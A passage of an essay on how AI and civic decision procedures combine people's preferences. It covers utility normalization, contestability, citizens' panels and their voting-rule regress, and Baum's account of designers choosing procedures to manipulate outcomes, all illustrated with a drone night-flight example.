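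Wojtowicz and colleagues fit a separate model for each person, so they never have to compare one person's "love" with another's. A developer who combined the profiles would have to make that comparison, and could not tell from the readable words how strong each person's "love" was.

None of these studies tested what happens when people contest the normalization itself. In the health scenarios the unit was given, in the food project the Borda rule made moving up one place in any ranking worth one point, and in the funding process everyone started with a virtual budget. A direct test would show people two normalizations of the same scores that produce different winners, then record whether they objected, what reasons they gave and whether the reviewer changed anything.

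### Does mathematics expose the choice or hide it?

Suppose the eight residents instead settled the drone rule in a two-hour meeting and agreed on A. Nobody would have stated how much one person's sleep counted against another's deliveries, and a resident who felt outvoted or outtalked would have no number to contest. Defenders of formal rules argue that a formula exposes this choice. Lee and colleagues see an opportunity in systems like theirs, which document both the individual models and how they are combined. Writing the models down also showed the nonprofit's staff that they had been applying different criteria, since some favoured mid-sized organisations and others large ones. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* makes a similar case for formal analysis, which lets people pinpoint the shortcomings of different procedures and compare them.

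Critics reply that most people can follow an argument in a meeting but not one about standard deviations, so using a formula shifts the choice to those who can read it. A night resident who can describe her sleepless nights to a neighbour may have nothing to say about whether influence should depend on the largest gap between her scores or the average squared gap. Published parameters can also look settled. A council that announces an exchange rate of 1 seems to have calculated it, and 1 looks more neutral than 0.71, although either may be defensible.

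The defenders can answer that experts could help residents, as *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* allows. But that depends on what help residents can get. The delivery company can afford a statistician, while the night residents may have to rely on an advocacy group, if one takes an interest. The city could pay for an adviser to work for anyone who wants to object, and publish the anonymised scores with a simple calculator so that anyone could try another scale or add a rule.

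Publishing both rates with their different winners also answers much of the worry that the calculation makes the matter look settled, because readers can see that it did not settle it. Part of the objection remains, because people at a meeting can invent a rule, such as an exception for medicine, that no exchange rate between A and B could produce. The city could therefore hold the meeting first to find the options and do the calculation afterwards, but someone would still have to decide which of those options to include in the calculation.

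### A citizens' panel and its own voting rule

If neither experts nor officials should choose the scale, the city could ask a panel of residents to do it. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* makes a similar proposal for the weights of different stakeholder groups. It recommends deciding such questions democratically, for instance through a deliberative council advised by experts, so that technical arguments don't override the public's views.

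The same paper lists several points in AI development where the public could have a say, including whether to build a system at all, which data to collect, how to label it and what to optimise. The groups may deserve different weights at each point. A panel that chose only the normalization would therefore have no say over much of what decides the outcome. In the drone example, the planning office settled the first of these questions when it left a total ban off the list. For a chatbot, the people who label the training data and the method that reconciles their disagreements can each set an exchange rate between people's utilities before anyone discusses what it should be.

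*Komitee Equal Shares* comes closest to putting the panel idea into practice. Before the funding rule runs, a committee of citizens defines fields that become parameters of the rule and affect which projects it can fund. However, the researchers had already chosen the kind of rule before the committee defined these fields.

A panel also needs a rule for its own vote. Suppose nine members rank three ways of deciding between A and B: range normalization, variance normalization and a simple head count.

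| Members | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Range | Variance | Head count |
| 3 | Head count | Variance | Range |
| 2 | Variance | Head count | Range |

If the scale with the most first choices wins, the panel adopts range normalization and the city bans night flights. If the panel compares the scales two at a time, variance normalization wins, beating range normalization by 5 to 4 and the head count by 6 to 3, and the city allows night flights. Somebody has to choose the panel's voting rule, and if a second panel chooses it, that panel needs a rule too. Asking the members to score the scales instead of ranking them would raise the original problem again, because someone would have to make nine people's scores comparable.

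Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, describes this regress in general terms. Decisions about whose values count, and how to measure and combine them, determine society's aggregate values, so designers can't use the aggregate to settle those decisions. Baum reports that another scholar calls this the "democratic imposition problem", in which a procedure meant to be legitimate has to start with values that somebody imposed.

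Elections have the same problem, and few people think voting is pointless. In practice, the regress stops at a body that people already accept, such as an elected council. It also stops mattering when every reasonable voting rule produces the same result. If seven of the nine members had put range normalization first, it would have won under both rules above. The council could therefore ask the panel to vote once and publish the result under several voting rules. If the results differed, as they do here, the council would have to make the decision itself and say so.

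A panel might still agree more easily about scales than residents do about drones, especially if it chose a scale for many future decisions, because its members would then know less about who would benefit. But no study described here has tried this, and members who know that they sleep lightly or order a lot of takeaway would have some idea of whether they would benefit.

### Choosing the procedure for its result

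The people who set the procedure may want a particular winner. Baum classifies manipulation by whether it affects standing, measurement or aggregation, and by whether it happens during a system's design or its use. Designers can give standing only to their allies, ask loaded questions, or combine views the way gerrymandering combines voters. Once a system is in use, others can discourage their opponents from taking part, change people's values through propaganda or, in the most extreme case, kill those who disagree. Outsiders can also hack the system or pressure its designers.

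A notice can be entirely true and still offer people little protection. Baum points out that designers who have several defensible options can work out which one gives them the result they want and then defend it on its merits. Suppose an official who wants night flights has seen the scores. She can adopt variance normalization and cite Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, who consider it the best of the scales they compare. An official who wants the ban can adopt range normalization and point out that duplicate rules don't affect it. Both would be giving good reasons, but not the ones that led to their choice. Baum compares designers who misuse social choice in this way to authoritarian governments that hold sham elections for a "veneer of legitimacy".

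Recording when each choice was made would catch some of this. Wojtowicz and colleagues registered their hypotheses publicly before they ran their experiments, which stops researchers from fitting a hypothesis to the results. The city can publish the scale, the list and the reasons before it collects any scores, which is why the sample notice gives the month of each decision. Publishing first works less well when officials can guess the scores. If the whole town knows who complains about the noise and who orders at midnight, an official could estimate both exchange rates without reading any forms. Fixing one scale for many decisions would make this harder, because the official would have to predict who would gain across all of them.

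Baum defines manipulation to include any action that moves the aggregate towards what the actor wants, so the definition also covers honest persuasion. A resident who convinces the review panel to use another scale is manipulating the result in this sense, and a procedure that people can contest encourages this. Baum therefore looks for ways to separate good manipulation from bad. Manipulation might count as good because the existing social choice process supports it, because it improves how the process decides whose values count or how to measure and combine them, or because some independent ethical theory justifies it.

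The existing process would not help if the city's rules let an official choose the scale after reading the forms. Judging whether a change improves the process requires a view about which scale is better, and the residents disagree about that. Baum concludes that the standard for judging manipulation cannot come from society's aggregate values. The review panel could still ask for consistency. If a service resident argues that variance normalization gives people a more equal say, the panel could require that resident to accept the same scale in the next decision, even if it then favoured the night residents.
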